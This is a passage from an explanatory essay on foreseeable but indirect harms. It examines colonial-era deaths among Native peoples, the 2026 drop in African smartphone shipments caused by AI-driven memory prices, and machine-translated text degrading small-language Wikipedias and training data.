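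Whether a case counts as genocide can also depend on which group is meant. Moses notes that the roughly 300,000 people living in Australia in 1788 belonged to hundreds of distinct peoples with their own languages. He writes that if colonists from Australia had exterminated the Slovenians, no European scholar would accept the argument that this was not genocide because the rest of Europe survived. By the same reasoning, the deliberate destruction of one Aboriginal people would be genocide even if no plan covered the whole continent.

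A harm that falls outside the legal definition can still be a serious wrong, just as a killing that isn't murder can still be manslaughter, which is also a serious crime. People sometimes overlook this and argue as if any such harm were an innocent accident.

### Whether disease accounts excuse colonisers

Jones argues that explanations based on "no immunity" can relieve people of guilt, intentionally or not, because if contact was inevitable and infection unstoppable, nobody is to blame. He quotes the economist Thomas Sowell, who wrote that "the unwitting spread of diseases is morally neutral". Stannard complained that by concentrating on microbes, writers had made the deaths of tens of millions of people seem inadvertent. Ostler says the virgin-soil theory gives colonisers an "alibi", and Bunk's *The Empire of All Maladies* objects to blaming "invisible, chance forces" instead of war and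 theft.

Jones's clearest example comes from South Africa, where many African miners caught tuberculosis. White doctors said that Africans were especially susceptible because they were new to the disease. The historian Randall Packard found that this explanation drew attention away from the miners' terrible living conditions. That made it useful to anyone who did not want to improve them.

One reply is that a claim about causes is not an excuse. If someone locks a man out of his house on a freezing night and he dies of pneumonia, a doctor who records pneumonia as the cause of death does not excuse the person who locked him out. Jones himself acknowledges that many writers who emphasise immunity also condemn how Europeans treated Native Americans, and Stannard once cited lack of immunity as one reason for the decline of the Hawaiian population.

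The political use of a theory is also little evidence of whether it is true. Emphasising disease can serve to defend colonisers, but some historians emphasised it to rebut the old idea that the Aztecs and Incas lost because they were gullible or backward.

Sowell's remark is reasonable when applied to a sailor who carries smallpox without knowing it, but misleading as an explanation of the whole population decline, because it omits the forced labour, the lost harvests and the sick who had nobody to bring them water.

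### When a harm continues after people know about it

A fair way to apply the four levels of knowledge to a long-running harm is to judge each new decision by what people knew when they made it, rather than give the whole history one label. This makes a big difference in judging the forced removal of Native nations in the United States.

In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, under which the government moved Native nations east of the Mississippi to territory further west. Ostler describes how the Army drove about 16,000 Cherokee from their homes in 1838 and held them for months in camps without enough food, shelter or clean water.

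| Stage of the Cherokee removal | Deaths |
|---|---|
| In the camps | About 2,000 |
| On the journey west | About 1,500 |
| In the first months after arrival | About 500 |
| Total | About 4,000, or 25 percent |

Most died of diseases such as dysentery, measles and whooping cough. Officials might not have foreseen the first deaths in the camps. But after hundreds had died, keeping the others in the same conditions meant accepting more deaths.

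The Sauk and Mesquakie had to move four times, from Illinois to two successive places in Iowa, then to Kansas and finally to Oklahoma. Their population fell from 6,000 in 1832 to 900 in 1869. That is an average loss of about 5 percent a year for 37 years:

$$6{,}000 \times 0.95^{37} \approx 900$$

Some of the loss came from a war with American forces in 1832, but Ostler attributes most of it to disease, hunger and low birth rates. He calls the catastrophe a "direct and foreseeable consequence" of decisions to take the land. That seems right, though it may be too mild for the later moves, because by the time officials ordered the fourth, they had more than thirty years of evidence about what removal did to these people.

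The removal plan would still have worked if everyone had arrived in good health, so by the test used for the siege, the deaths were foreseen and accepted rather than intended. Quinn's distinction makes the judgement harsher, because the government used force on the people who died.

A single campaign can also include harms at different levels. In the winter of 1863 to 1864, the Army destroyed the Navajos' cornfields and peach trees to force them onto a barren reservation at Bosque Redondo, in New Mexico. The Army intended the resulting hunger to make them surrender. Several hundred of the 8,000 to 9,000 people died on the march, and as many as 2,500 died of disease and starvation over the next four years. Nobody's plan required those later deaths, but the government could have stopped them at any time by letting the Navajos go home, which Navajo leaders finally persuaded it to do.

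Lewy objects that most Native Americans who died of disease died well before the removals, sometimes after very little contact with Europeans. His objection is relevant to the total number of deaths, but not to whether officials were responsible for the Cherokee who died in their camps.

### Testing the general claim

The five cases give good support to the claim that much of the harm was indirect. They show that it was unintended only in the narrow sense that few of the people responsible needed the deaths to achieve their aims. Very little of it was impossible to foresee. The earliest epidemics in the Americas are the most likely exceptions, and even there the settlers soon made things worse in ways they could see.

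However, a collection of cases about germs, trade and fallout was always likely to support the claim. A fairer test is a place where the stronger group openly wanted the weaker one gone.

### California, 1846 to 1873

California's Native population fell from about 150,000 to 30,000 between 1846 and 1873. USC Shoah Foundation's *Benjamin Madley presents on the genocide of California Indians* summarises a lecture by Madley, the historian who has done the most detailed count of the killings. He found evidence of 370 massacres and estimates that vigilantes, militiamen and soldiers killed between 9,492 and 16,094 Native people, and probably more. Native Californians killed fewer than 1,500 non-Native people in the same period.

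California's non-Native population rose from about 14,000 before the discovery of gold in 1848 to more than 360,000 in 1860. In 1850 the first elected legislature barred Native people from voting, sitting on juries or testifying in court, so a killer had little to fear from Native witnesses. In 1851 the governor told lawmakers that a "war of extermination" would continue until the Indians were extinct.

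The governor worded this as a prediction, so the spending is better evidence of what the state wanted. California took out loans and issued bonds to pay for militia campaigns. Madley estimates that the state spent about $1.7 million, a huge sum at the time, according to Blakemore in History.com. In 1861 Congress paid expenses for these operations. Not every official supported indiscriminate killing. Governor John Weller told a militia commander in 1859 to spare women and children, but Lewy writes that this had little effect. That campaign targeted the Yuki people of Round Valley, whose population fell from about 5,000 to 300 by 1864.

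Wikipedia's *California genocide* lists other researchers' lower estimates of the number killed. The last column below compares each figure with the population decline of 120,000.

| Estimate of violent deaths | Number | Compared with the decline |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson | No more than 2,000 | Up to 1.7% |
| Cook | 4,300 | 3.6% |
| Madley, lower figure | 9,492 | 7.9% |
| Madley, upper figure | 16,094 | 13.4% |

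The estimates may not all use the same definition of a killing. The population decline also reflects births and people leaving the area, not only deaths. Even so, the known killings are far too few to account for most of the decline. In an excerpt in Truthout's *The Hidden History of How California Was Built on Genocide*, Madley writes that starvation, exposure and disease also caused thousands of deaths and kept the population from recovering.

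The other 87 percent or more was not necessarily unintended. Officials moved many Native people to reservations and controlled their food there. At Round Valley, according to the summary of Madley's lecture, workers at one stage received 480 to 910 calories a day, and later only 160 to 390. The reservations had hundreds of cattle, but Native people were not allowed to eat the meat. Neglect or theft could explain some shortages without any wish to kill, but anyone who fed a labourer 390 calories a day for long would have expected that person to die.

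Lewy rejects the charge of genocide against the United States as a whole, but he accepts that some of the massacres in California might meet the legal definition. He also considers disease the most important cause of the decline in the state's Native population. These views are compatible, because a government can try to destroy a people even if disease kills more of them than violence does. His claim that genocide was never American policy is harder to accept, at least in the case of California, where the state government paid for the campaigns with public money.

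California is therefore a counterexample to any version of the general claim that treats deliberate killing as a minor or incidental part of such encounters. It also shows that indirect harm can be enormous even where the violence is deliberate, and that both can serve the same purpose.

### Smallpox blankets at Fort Pitt

People sometimes cite a much smaller event as proof that the epidemics were deliberate. In 1763 several Native nations were attacking British forts west of the Allegheny Mountains. Around 24 June, two traders at Fort Pitt, in what is now Pittsburgh, gave two Delaware visitors blankets and a handkerchief from the fort's smallpox hospital. One trader wrote in his journal, "I hope it will have the desired effect."

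The British commander-in-chief, Jeffrey Amherst, separately urged Colonel Henry Bouquet to use blankets to infect Native people. His letters date from July, after the traders' gift, so they can't have prompted it. Nobody knows whether Bouquet followed Amherst's suggestion.

The traders' intention is clear, but the effect of the blankets is very uncertain. Lewy points out that smallpox was already present among the nations of Ohio. Hundreds died in a later outbreak, but they could have caught the disease from someone who had never touched the blankets. By the standard used here, the traders intended the harm whether or not their plan worked.

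Lewy knows of no other documented case of deliberate infection in North America. He rejects the accusation that the US Army gave infected blankets to the Mandan at Fort Clark, on the Missouri River, in 1837. According to the journal that accusers cite, a steamboat passenger brought the disease. One proven attempt shows that some colonists were willing to use disease as a weapon, but it can't explain epidemics that had started more than two centuries earlier.

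### Why there is no reliable overall share

No one can calculate what proportion of the harm across all such encounters was indirect or unintended, partly because causes interact, as disease and conquest did in the Americas.

The selection of cases is another problem. Historians write about catastrophes more often than about ships that arrived without incident. The five cases in the table are well documented and suit the question of indirect harm, so the fact that all five involved it is not evidence of how common it is. Choosing five massacres could make direct killing look universal in the same way. A fair estimate would need a list of all contacts between stronger and weaker groups, including those that did little damage, and no such list exists.

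The surviving records are also one-sided. Officials, soldiers and missionaries wrote most of them, and killers had reasons to leave things out. Madley visited Native communities in California to share his findings, and those visits often led to further discoveries. Decker cites Alan Swedlund's judgement that the old population figures for New England are too poor to support firm conclusions.

Native testimony can fill some gaps. Ostler (2015), in *Evolving the discussion of what Columbus began*, found many examples of Native people accusing Europeans or Americans of wanting to kill them all. Earlier scholars had mentioned these accusations only in passing. They are good evidence of how people understood what was happening to them, but they need the same checking as a colonist's letter. In the 1830s, for instance, some Native people in western Oregon said that a trader had released malaria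 from a vial. Mosquitoes spread malaria, so the epidemic can't have begun this way, but the accusation shows how little the accusers trusted the traders.

Contact also spread things that helped people. Potatoes fed Māori families as well as war parties. In 1801 President Thomas Jefferson ordered the vaccination of Native Americans against smallpox. Vaccination went slowly because some Native people suspected a trick and some officials took little interest, but according to the demographer Russell Thornton it eventually reduced deaths.

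Such benefits often went to different people from those who were harmed, so subtracting them from the harms would not give a meaningful total. A vaccine that protected one family in the 1830s did not help another that died in a removal camp. Leaving the benefits out would also distort the picture, since the vaccine reached Native communities through some of the same contacts that had brought them smallpox.

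## AI demand for memory chips and the price of phones in Africa

In the third quarter of 2026, phone makers shipped 13.7 million smartphones to Africa, down from 22.8 million a year earlier. The research firm Omdia links this 40 percent fall to rising component costs and weak currencies, according to Telecompaper's *African smartphone shipments plunge 40% in Q3*. The most important of these components is memory, which has become much more expensive since late 2025, largely because companies building AI data centres are buying so much of it. As with the bison hides, the demand came from distant buyers who had nothing against the people it affected, but here the harm came almost entirely from the higher price of memory.

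### How data centres compete with phones

Phones and data centres both need DRAM, the fast working memory that holds whatever a processor is using. AI chips need a kind called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in which makers stack DRAM chips so that data can move in and out faster. All DRAM is made from silicon discs called wafers. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) reports that HBM takes three times as many wafers as DDR5, the ordinary memory in new computers, to produce the same amount of memory, and that this ratio rises with each generation of HBM.

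Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90 percent of the world's DRAM. According to The Next Web's *AI is killing the cheap smartphone*, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is used in AI chips, took 2 percent of memory makers' wafers in 2023 and should take 20 percent by the end of 2026. Out of every 100 wafers, that would leave 80 for everything else instead of 98, a fall of 18 percent.

IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) calls this a "zero-sum game", which is true of any single wafer but slightly misleading about total supply. Makers fit more memory on each wafer every year. Micron expected the industry to ship about 20 percent more DRAM in 2026 than in 2025, but demand grew much faster.

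AI companies buy ordinary DRAM and flash storage for their data centres as well as HBM. Nvidia's newest AI systems even use the low-power DRAM found in phones. Flash, which stores a phone's apps and photos, is a different product from DRAM, so the three-to-one ratio can't directly explain its price. Yet the price of flash for phones rose by more than 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026, compared with more than 50 percent for DRAM, according to Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Surge Triggers Shifts in Smartphone BOM Structure* (2026).

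Phone makers can't easily outbid these customers. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will account for 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. Memory makers profit from both groups. In the quarter Micron reported in December 2025, its phone and PC unit shipped less memory than in the previous quarter, but the unit's revenue rose 13 percent because prices were higher.

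### Why the cheapest phones suffer most

By August 2026 phone makers were paying over 300 percent more for memory than a year earlier, or more than four times as much, according to IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026). The table applies a fourfold increase to two phones with invented starting costs. The results are close to the published estimates.

| | Phone that sold for $90 | Phone that sold for $800 |
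|---|---|---|
| Memory, before | $14 | $50 |
| All other parts | $46 | $285 |
| Total parts, before | $60 | $335 |
| Memory, after | $56 | $200 |
| Total parts, after | $102 | $485 |
| Rise in the cost of parts | $42 (70%) | $150 (45%) |
| Memory as a share of parts, after | 55% | 41% |
| Price needed to cover the rise | $132 (up 47%) | $950 (up 19%) |

Counterpoint Research's *Reshuffling the BoM* (2026) estimates that parts for low-end phones cost 70 percent more in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, almost entirely because of memory, and that parts for premium phones cost nearly 50 percent more. Counterpoint Research's *Accessible Flagship Smartphones Might be the Best Value for Consumers in 2026* (2026) estimates that memory makes up as much as 40 percent of the cost of parts in a phone with a wholesale price of about $800, and expects the phone's retail price to rise by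 more than $200. This example probably understates the problem for the cheapest phones, since Omdia, as quoted by the technology journalist Philip Elmer-DeWitt, found that memory already exceeded 64 percent of the cost of parts in phones under $99 in the first quarter.

The two phones differ more in how much money is left after paying for parts than in the gap between 70 and 45 percent. At its old price, the $800 phone still brings in $315 more than its parts cost. Parts for the $90 phone now cost $12 more than the phone used to sell for, before assembly and shipping. Its maker has to raise the price by almost half or stop making it. Many makers have cut these models and put the memory they can get into more expensive ones. According to Android Authority, Omdia expects shipments of phones over $400 to grow by 5.7 percent in 2026 and shipments of cheaper phones to fall by more than a fifth.

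Buyers of cheap phones also have the least room to pay more. In 2024 the median entry-level smartphone in sub-Saharan Africa cost about $39, or 26 percent of monthly GDP per person, according to figures from the mobile operators' association GSMA that appear in 凤凰网's *暴跌40%！全球最惨手机市场诞生* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix. Those figures imply a monthly GDP of about $150 per person. In March 2026 Counterpoint Research expected low-end phones to go up by around $30. Adding that to the GSMA price gives:

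$$\frac{39 + 30}{150} = 46\%$$

### How far shipments fell

Three research firms track these markets. Omdia reports on Africa alone, Counterpoint combines Africa with the Middle East, and the IDC figures below are worldwide.

| Firm and market | Period in 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia: smartphones, Africa | Third quarter | Down 40% |
| Omdia: smartphones under $100, Africa | Third quarter | Down nearly 70% |
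| Omdia: basic phones, Africa | Third quarter | Up 27% |
| Omdia: smartphones, world | Third quarter | Down 20% |
| Counterpoint: smartphones, Middle East and Africa | Third quarter | Down 25% |
| Counterpoint: smartphones, world | Third quarter | Down 20% |
| IDC: smartphones under $100, world | Second quarter | Down almost 60% |
| IDC: smartphones, world | Whole year (forecast) | Down 16.7% |

The Omdia figures come from 凤凰网, the Counterpoint figures from Gibson's *MEA smartphone market in deepest-ever decline* (2026), and the IDC figures from IDC itself.

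Omdia and Counterpoint agree about the world market but not about the region. Counterpoint's region includes the rich Gulf states, and Samsung and Apple, which lost few sales, have 43 percent of the market there. That explains some of the gap, but the firms' methods may also differ. Omdia reports that shipments by Transsion, the Chinese company that leads the African market, fell by 43 percent in Africa. Counterpoint reports falls of 27 and 15 percent for two of Transsion's main brands across the wider region.

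The 40 percent figure also exaggerates the longer trend, because the third quarter of 2025 was unusually good. African shipments had grown by 24 percent that quarter, and shipments of phones under $100 by 57 percent. Measured against 2024 instead, the fall is smaller:

$$\frac{22.8}{1.24} \approx 18.4 \text{ million}, \qquad \frac{13.7}{18.4} \approx 0.74$$

Total shipments were therefore about 26 percent lower than two years earlier, and shipments of phones under $100 were about 50 percent lower. Shipments to Africa rose 3 percent in the first quarter of 2026, partly because makers sent phones early, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Smartphone Market Grows 3% in Q1 2026*, so some of the phones missing from the third quarter may already have been in shops. Shipment figures also leave out second-hand phones, which many people bought instead.

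Omdia expects smartphone shipments to Africa to drop by 23 percent in 2026 and by another 25 percent in 2027. If that happens, Africa will receive 42 percent fewer new smartphones in 2027 than in 2025.

### Currencies, war and cautious chipmakers

Phone shipments fell by 47 percent in Nigeria, 41 percent in Egypt and 35 percent in Kenya, but only 20 percent in South Africa. Memory prices are much the same everywhere, so they can't explain these differences. 凤凰网 attributes the fall in Nigeria to a shortage of dollars and high fuel prices, and the fall in Egypt to a weaker currency and inflation. In South Africa, many people get phones on contract from a mobile operator and pay in instalments. Import rules also matter. In the first quarter, shipments fell by 28 percent in Algeria, which restricted imports, and rose by 6 percent in Morocco, which had cut its import duty, according to TelecomLead.

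The US-Iran war also raised costs everywhere by making oil and transport more expensive. In May, IDC (2026) named the war as a second cause of the worldwide decline but still considered the memory shortage the main one.

Another explanation is that memory makers were slow to expand. A new factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion, and companies such as Qimonda in Germany and Elpida in Japan collapsed after earlier booms ended. The Next Web argues that the survivors learned to leave some demand unmet on purpose. Micron promised investors in December 2025 that it would stay "disciplined" in its spending, but in the same remarks it raised its planned spending for the year from $18 billion to $20 billion. It has since raised the figure to about $27 billion, according to Futurum's *Micron Q3 FY 2026*. The shortage is therefore better explained by memory makers' caution before the boom than by their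 current spending. This explanation is also compatible with blaming AI, because a surge in demand raises prices this much only when supply can't catch up.

The Internet Governance Project's *Thank the China hawks for higher prices of digital devices* (2026) blames policy towards China for the higher prices. More Chinese memory would help, but Chinese makers are charging shortage prices too. According to TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026), CXMT, the country's largest DRAM maker, had a gross margin of 87 percent in the second quarter of 2026, meaning that production costs took up only 13 percent of its revenue.

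### Isolating the share due to AI

Estimating AI's share of the fall in African phone shipments would require knowing how much of the rise in memory prices comes from AI and how much of the fall in shipments comes from memory prices.

The second is easier. Researchers could compare phones whose costs depended heavily on memory before the shortage with phones whose costs did not, in the same country and months. The local currency and weak incomes would affect sales of both kinds, so a difference in how much their sales fell would suggest that memory costs were the cause. Feir and colleagues compared bison nations with other Native nations in the same way. Researchers would need actual sales and shop prices for each model, rather than shipments, and would have to allow for cheap phones having poorer buyers.

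To answer the first question, economists would have to estimate what memory would have cost if data centres had kept buying at their earlier rate. That is harder, because memory makers would have built different factories in that case.

Even with good data, the causes would not add up neatly. Suppose that memory raises a phone's price by 40 percent in dollars, and that the dollar itself becomes 20 percent more expensive in the local currency:

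$$1.4 \times 1.2 = 1.68$$

The buyer pays 68 percent more. That is 8 points above the sum of the two increases because they compound, much as disease and conquest made each other deadlier in the Americas.

The price of memory is probably the main reason the cheapest phones are disappearing, and AI demand is probably the main reason memory is so expensive. Shipments of cheap phones fell sharply in many countries at once, which the rising cost of parts can explain but African currencies can't. In India, for example, shipments of phones under $100 fell by 59 percent in the first quarter, according to The Next Web. Currencies, incomes and access to credit better explain why some African countries lost more than others.

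### What people lose

The harm to users is much less certain than the fall in shipments, because the research firms count phones and don't track what happens to people who go without one. Someone who keeps an old smartphone for another year loses little at first, but a student or trader who was about to buy their first one loses more.

The 27 percent rise in basic phones suggests that some people bought one instead of a smartphone. TelecomLead's *Africa Smartphone Market Grows 13% in 2025 to 84.4 mn* reports that smartphones were about 55 percent of all handsets shipped to Africa that year, which implies about 69 million basic phones, or roughly 17 million a quarter. A 27 percent increase would then be between 4 and 5 million phones, about half of the 9.1 million shortfall in smartphones. Even if every extra basic phone replaced a smartphone, the people behind the other half of the shortfall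 must have kept an old phone, bought a used one, gone without, or bought a phone that shops already had in stock.

The memory shortage shouldn't take away mobile money, which works on basic phones. Services such as M-Pesa in Kenya let people send and receive money through text menus, without an internet connection. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that M-Pesa had lifted about 2 percent of Kenyan households out of poverty, and most of its users at the time had basic phones. But people who can't afford a smartphone lose internet access, including online classes, maps, video calls, many kinds of work and most AI services. This loss could affect incomes, since research in Nigeria by Kalvin Bahia and colleagues found that households consumed more after mobile broadband reached their area. That research measured the effect of a network's arrival, not of phone prices,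 so its results can't simply be reversed to estimate the damage from this shortage.

The higher price transfers money from phone buyers to memory makers, so it is not an externality under the strict definition. But three companies dominate the memory market, and people with about $150 a month are paying more to some of the world's most profitable companies.

### Who saw it coming

On 18 December 2025, IDC warned that prices would rise most for low-end phones because their makers would have to pass the higher cost of memory on to buyers. Its pessimistic scenario for 2026 was that worldwide phone shipments would fall by 5.2 percent and average prices would rise by up to 8 percent. By August 2026, it was forecasting that shipments would fall by 16.7 percent and average prices would rise by 27.6 percent.

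A day before IDC's warning, Micron told investors that it was disappointed to be unable to meet demand "across all market segments" and that the shortage would last beyond 2026. The memory makers therefore knew that some customers would go without, and they continued to favour data centres, so the harm counts as foreseen and accepted on the four levels of knowledge. For the AI companies, the effect on cheap phones was foreseeable by December 2025 at the latest, though how many of their executives thought about it is unknown. Their plans required memory but did not depend on anyone else lacking it, so the harm was unintended. A single company could have done little to reduce the harm by buying less, because its competitors would have bought most of the memory it left.

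### Loans, tax cuts and new factories

Loans are the quickest response to higher phone prices. The mobile operator Vodacom now offers them to prepaid customers in all its African markets, and operators and lenders in Nigeria are promoting instalment plans, according to 凤凰网. Spread over a year, the $132 phone in the example costs $11 a month before interest. Loans help people who can borrow, but the phone still costs $42 more than before.

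Governments can cut taxes almost as fast. Morocco reduced its import duty on smartphones from 17.5 to 2.5 percent. If the duty applied to the full price of the example phone, a buyer would have paid about $106 before the shortage. With the shortage, the phone would cost $155 under the old duty and $135 under the new one, so the cut cancels about two-fifths of the increase. South Africa had already removed a 9 percent tax by November 2025, according to Pluboard's *Nigeria smartphone imports jump 29% in third quarter on steady naira* (2025). Memory prices are still rising, though, and a tax that has already been removed can't be cut again to offset further increases.

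TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise more slowly in 2027, by 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter, 3 to 8 percent in the second and no more than 5 percent in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Together, these increases would still leave DRAM between 8 and 31 percent more expensive at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026.

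Prices are unlikely to fall much until there are more factories. In December 2025 Micron expected its first new plant in Idaho to produce wafers in mid-2027, a second to open by the end of 2028 and one in New York to add supply from 2030. Futurum reports that Micron expects new plants to contribute more meaningfully in 2028, but not enough to meet demand. IDC also expects supply to stabilise that year, yet it declares the era of the cheap smartphone "over". Cheap phones may still return, since very high profits give chipmakers a strong reason to expand, but much of the new capacity may not make memory for phones. Micron said the money it added to its 2026 budget would go mainly to HBM, and The Next Web reports that CXMT plans to convert about 20 percent of its capacity to HBM.

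## Machine translation and languages with few speakers

People who can afford a smartphone may still find little to read on it in their own language, and some of that may be machine-written. Free translation tools let anyone publish pages in a language they can't read. A garbled page in Greenlandic, which has roughly 60,000 speakers, may have no readers who might notice and fix it, while a garbled page in English has millions.

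Badly translated pages can also make later tools worse. Companies train language models on text from the web, so if much of the text in a language is poor machine translation, a model learns the mistakes too. People then use the model to publish more pages. This feedback loop can start without anyone intending harm. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) notes that some people adding such text want to help the language but can't judge whether their work is accurate.

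### Why a small language suffers more from the same error rate

The numbers in this example are invented. A small language starts with 1,000 sound web pages and English with 1,000,000. In each round, people add 1,000 machine-translated pages in the small language and 100,000 in English. The translation tool is equally good in both languages and spoils 20 percent of pages by itself. It also copies mistakes from the pages it learned from. If a share $f$ of the existing pages is faulty, the share of new pages that are faulty is:

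$$q = 0.2 + 0.8f$$

In the first round, 200 of the small language's new pages are faulty, which is 10 percent of its 2,000 pages. In the second round, $q$ rises to 0.28, which adds 280 faulty pages, so 480 of 3,000 pages are faulty.

| Language | New faulty pages that readers correct | Faulty after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language | None | 10% | 20% | 26% |
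| Small language | 9 in 10 | 1% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| English | None | 1.8% | 4.9% | 7.5% |
| English | 9 in 10 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

English does better partly because it has so much sound text to dilute the mistakes. Corrections matter even more than the amount of text, since a small language whose readers correct mistakes ends up better off than English without corrections. But a language with few speakers usually has few people to make corrections, so the weak point in the four-link chain is the last link, the people who could stop the harm.

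The example leaves out new writing by fluent speakers and any filtering by AI developers, both of which would slow the damage. It is also extreme, because after five rounds machines have produced 83 percent of the small language's pages.

### What happened to the small Wikipedias

Wikipedia matters to small languages because it is free, easy to copy and sometimes one of the largest collections of text they have online. In September 2025, MIT Technology Review published Jacob Judah's investigation of several small editions, *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. It found that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written almost all of the Greenlandic edition. According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the edition, found many pages that looked like Greenlandic only to outsiders and were often unreadable or wrong.

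Judah's figures for other editions are estimates. Volunteers on four African-language editions thought that 40 to 60 percent of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine itself audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages.

Such judgements can vary widely between people. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), which describes a large collection of web text, reports that one Czech reader marked 34 percent of sampled documents as unnatural, while another marked 1 percent. The volunteers probably had an easier task, since translation tools make more obvious mistakes in Fulfulde or Inuktitut than in Czech, but a range of 40 to 60 percent from a few people is still a rough guide.

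*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked the editing records of 889 Wikipedia articles in many languages for signs of bots or Wikipedia's own translation tool. It flagged 44 of the 106 Swahili articles (41.5 percent), compared with 13.3 percent of articles overall. These figures don't measure quality, since an editor may have carefully corrected a translated draft. The check also recognised bots only by their usernames.

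On 12 September 2025, Wikipedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic edition. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* reproduces the announcement, in which a committee member wrote that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible, and machine-generated text was often nonsense that "could misrepresent the language". The one active administrator, who had academic training in Greenlandic, kept deleting such text but had no community to help. The committee moved any remaining content to the Incubator, where volunteers can develop an edition until it is ready to open.

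The translation tools did not create that lack of contributors, since Greenlanders had left the edition mostly empty before machine translation filled it. The announcement also mentions a negative attitude towards the project in Greenland, and Eurac Research describes the older problem that public authorities there still often write legal documents in Danish.

### From web pages to language models

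The best evidence that bad pages get into models' training data comes from Yiddish, which has about a million speakers. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a widely used collection of training text. They looked for web addresses suggesting that a page was one of many automatic translations of the same site, and checked hundreds of sites and pages by hand.

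| Pages labelled as Yiddish in mC4 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From known Yiddish sources | 60,587 | 42.2% |
| Machine-translated | 42,765 | 29.8% |
| Actually Hebrew | 31,485 | 21.9% |
| Other | 8,871 | 6.2% |

The machine-translated share is a minimum, because the method would miss a translated page with an ordinary web address. The collection predates ChatGPT, so older translation tools produced these pages.

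Yiddish has many everyday words from Hebrew and Aramaic, which poor translators tend to replace with Germanic ones. These words made up 10.2 percent of the text from known Yiddish sources but only 3.6 percent of the machine-translated pages. Katz and colleagues then looked for the same faults in Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model. When it translated English into Yiddish, these words made up 1.6 percent of its content words, compared with 6.2 percent in the original Yiddish versions. After further training on carefully chosen Yiddish text, the model's figure rose to 4.7 percent.

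This fits the feedback loop well, but it doesn't prove that machine-translated pages caused the model's bad Yiddish. Llama may have been trained on too little Yiddish and fallen back on German. The new training text was also about three times as large as the Yiddish part of mC4, so some of the improvement could come from the amount of text rather than its quality. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) made a more direct comparison and found that models trained on filtered Wikipedia text mostly matched or beat those trained on the unfiltered text, even though filtering removed a large share of the text. The gains were largest for the lowest-quality editions.

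For most small languages, the main source of training text is Bible sites rather than Wikipedia. *FineWeb2* (2025), another collection of training text, covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70 percent of them, more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, and most of those are from Bible sites. A model trained on scripture may learn correct grammar but few of the words needed for a bus timetable or a blood test.

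It is also unclear whether machine text is growing fastest in languages with few speakers. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 32.8 percent of English-only web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with 17.0 percent of pages with no English. The second figure combines every other language, from Spanish to Greenlandic, so the share in the smallest languages could be much higher.

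Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that small languages will suffer first from "model collapse", the loss of quality and variety when models learn from the output of earlier models. Rare patterns disappear first, and in a multilingual model these include small languages. AI also makes text cheap to produce, while human writing still depends on people with time and money, so the machine-made share of text could rise fastest in poor communities.

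The argument is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence for it. Jarvis and colleagues' demonstration uses GPT-2, a 2019 model, and the languages most affected were Swedish and Polish, which both have millions of speakers and plenty of text. They call the result preliminary and acknowledge research in which models stabilised after several generations. They also accept that enough real text might prevent a collapse, but a language with few texts is less likely to have enough.

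### Machine translation as a remedy

Machine-translated text can also improve a model when developers select and clean it. In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) trained a small model further on Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and measured its average score on a set of tests.

| Training text | Average score in Chichewa |
|---|---|
| No further training | 40.0 |
| Chichewa web text | 48.8 |
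| The same text, cleaned up by a language model | 49.4 |
| Cleaned Chichewa and English text | 49.6 |
| Cleaned Chichewa and English text, plus English text translated into Chichewa by machine | 51.8 |

The last gain may be overstated, because Zamir and colleagues used machine translation to produce ten of the tests, which could favor a model trained on machine-translated Chichewa. In the Yiddish study, the model trained on authentic text did worse than a competitor on two machine-translated tests. Still, the Chichewa result makes it hard to argue that all machine-translated text is harmful. Whether it does harm depends largely on how good the translation system is and whether anyone checks the output.

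Zamir and colleagues consider it infeasible to train a model directly on a language with fewer than about five million words online. They instead built a translator that turns an Inuktitut question into English for a model to answer, then translates the answer back. This was about 14 percent more accurate than asking the model in Inuktitut. Any mistake the translator makes ends up in the question the model receives or the answer the user reads.

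These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, so the newest models may do better. For many languages, nobody had systematically tested how well models translate. *Nsanku* (2026) tested 19 models on 43 languages of Ghana, and the major earlier benchmarks had covered only one of those languages, Twi.

### How editors of the English Wikipedia responded

In early 2026, editors of the English Wikipedia found AI translation errors there too, as 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports. Many came from translators paid by the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that uses language models for most of the work. One draft about a French noble family cited a page of a book that did not mention the family. In an article on the French Senate election of 1879, some paragraphs cited sources on unrelated subjects.

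Ilyas Lebleu, one of the editors, checked the first few translations on a list and found several errors. This shows that the problem went beyond a few notorious articles, but the sample was too small to estimate an error rate.

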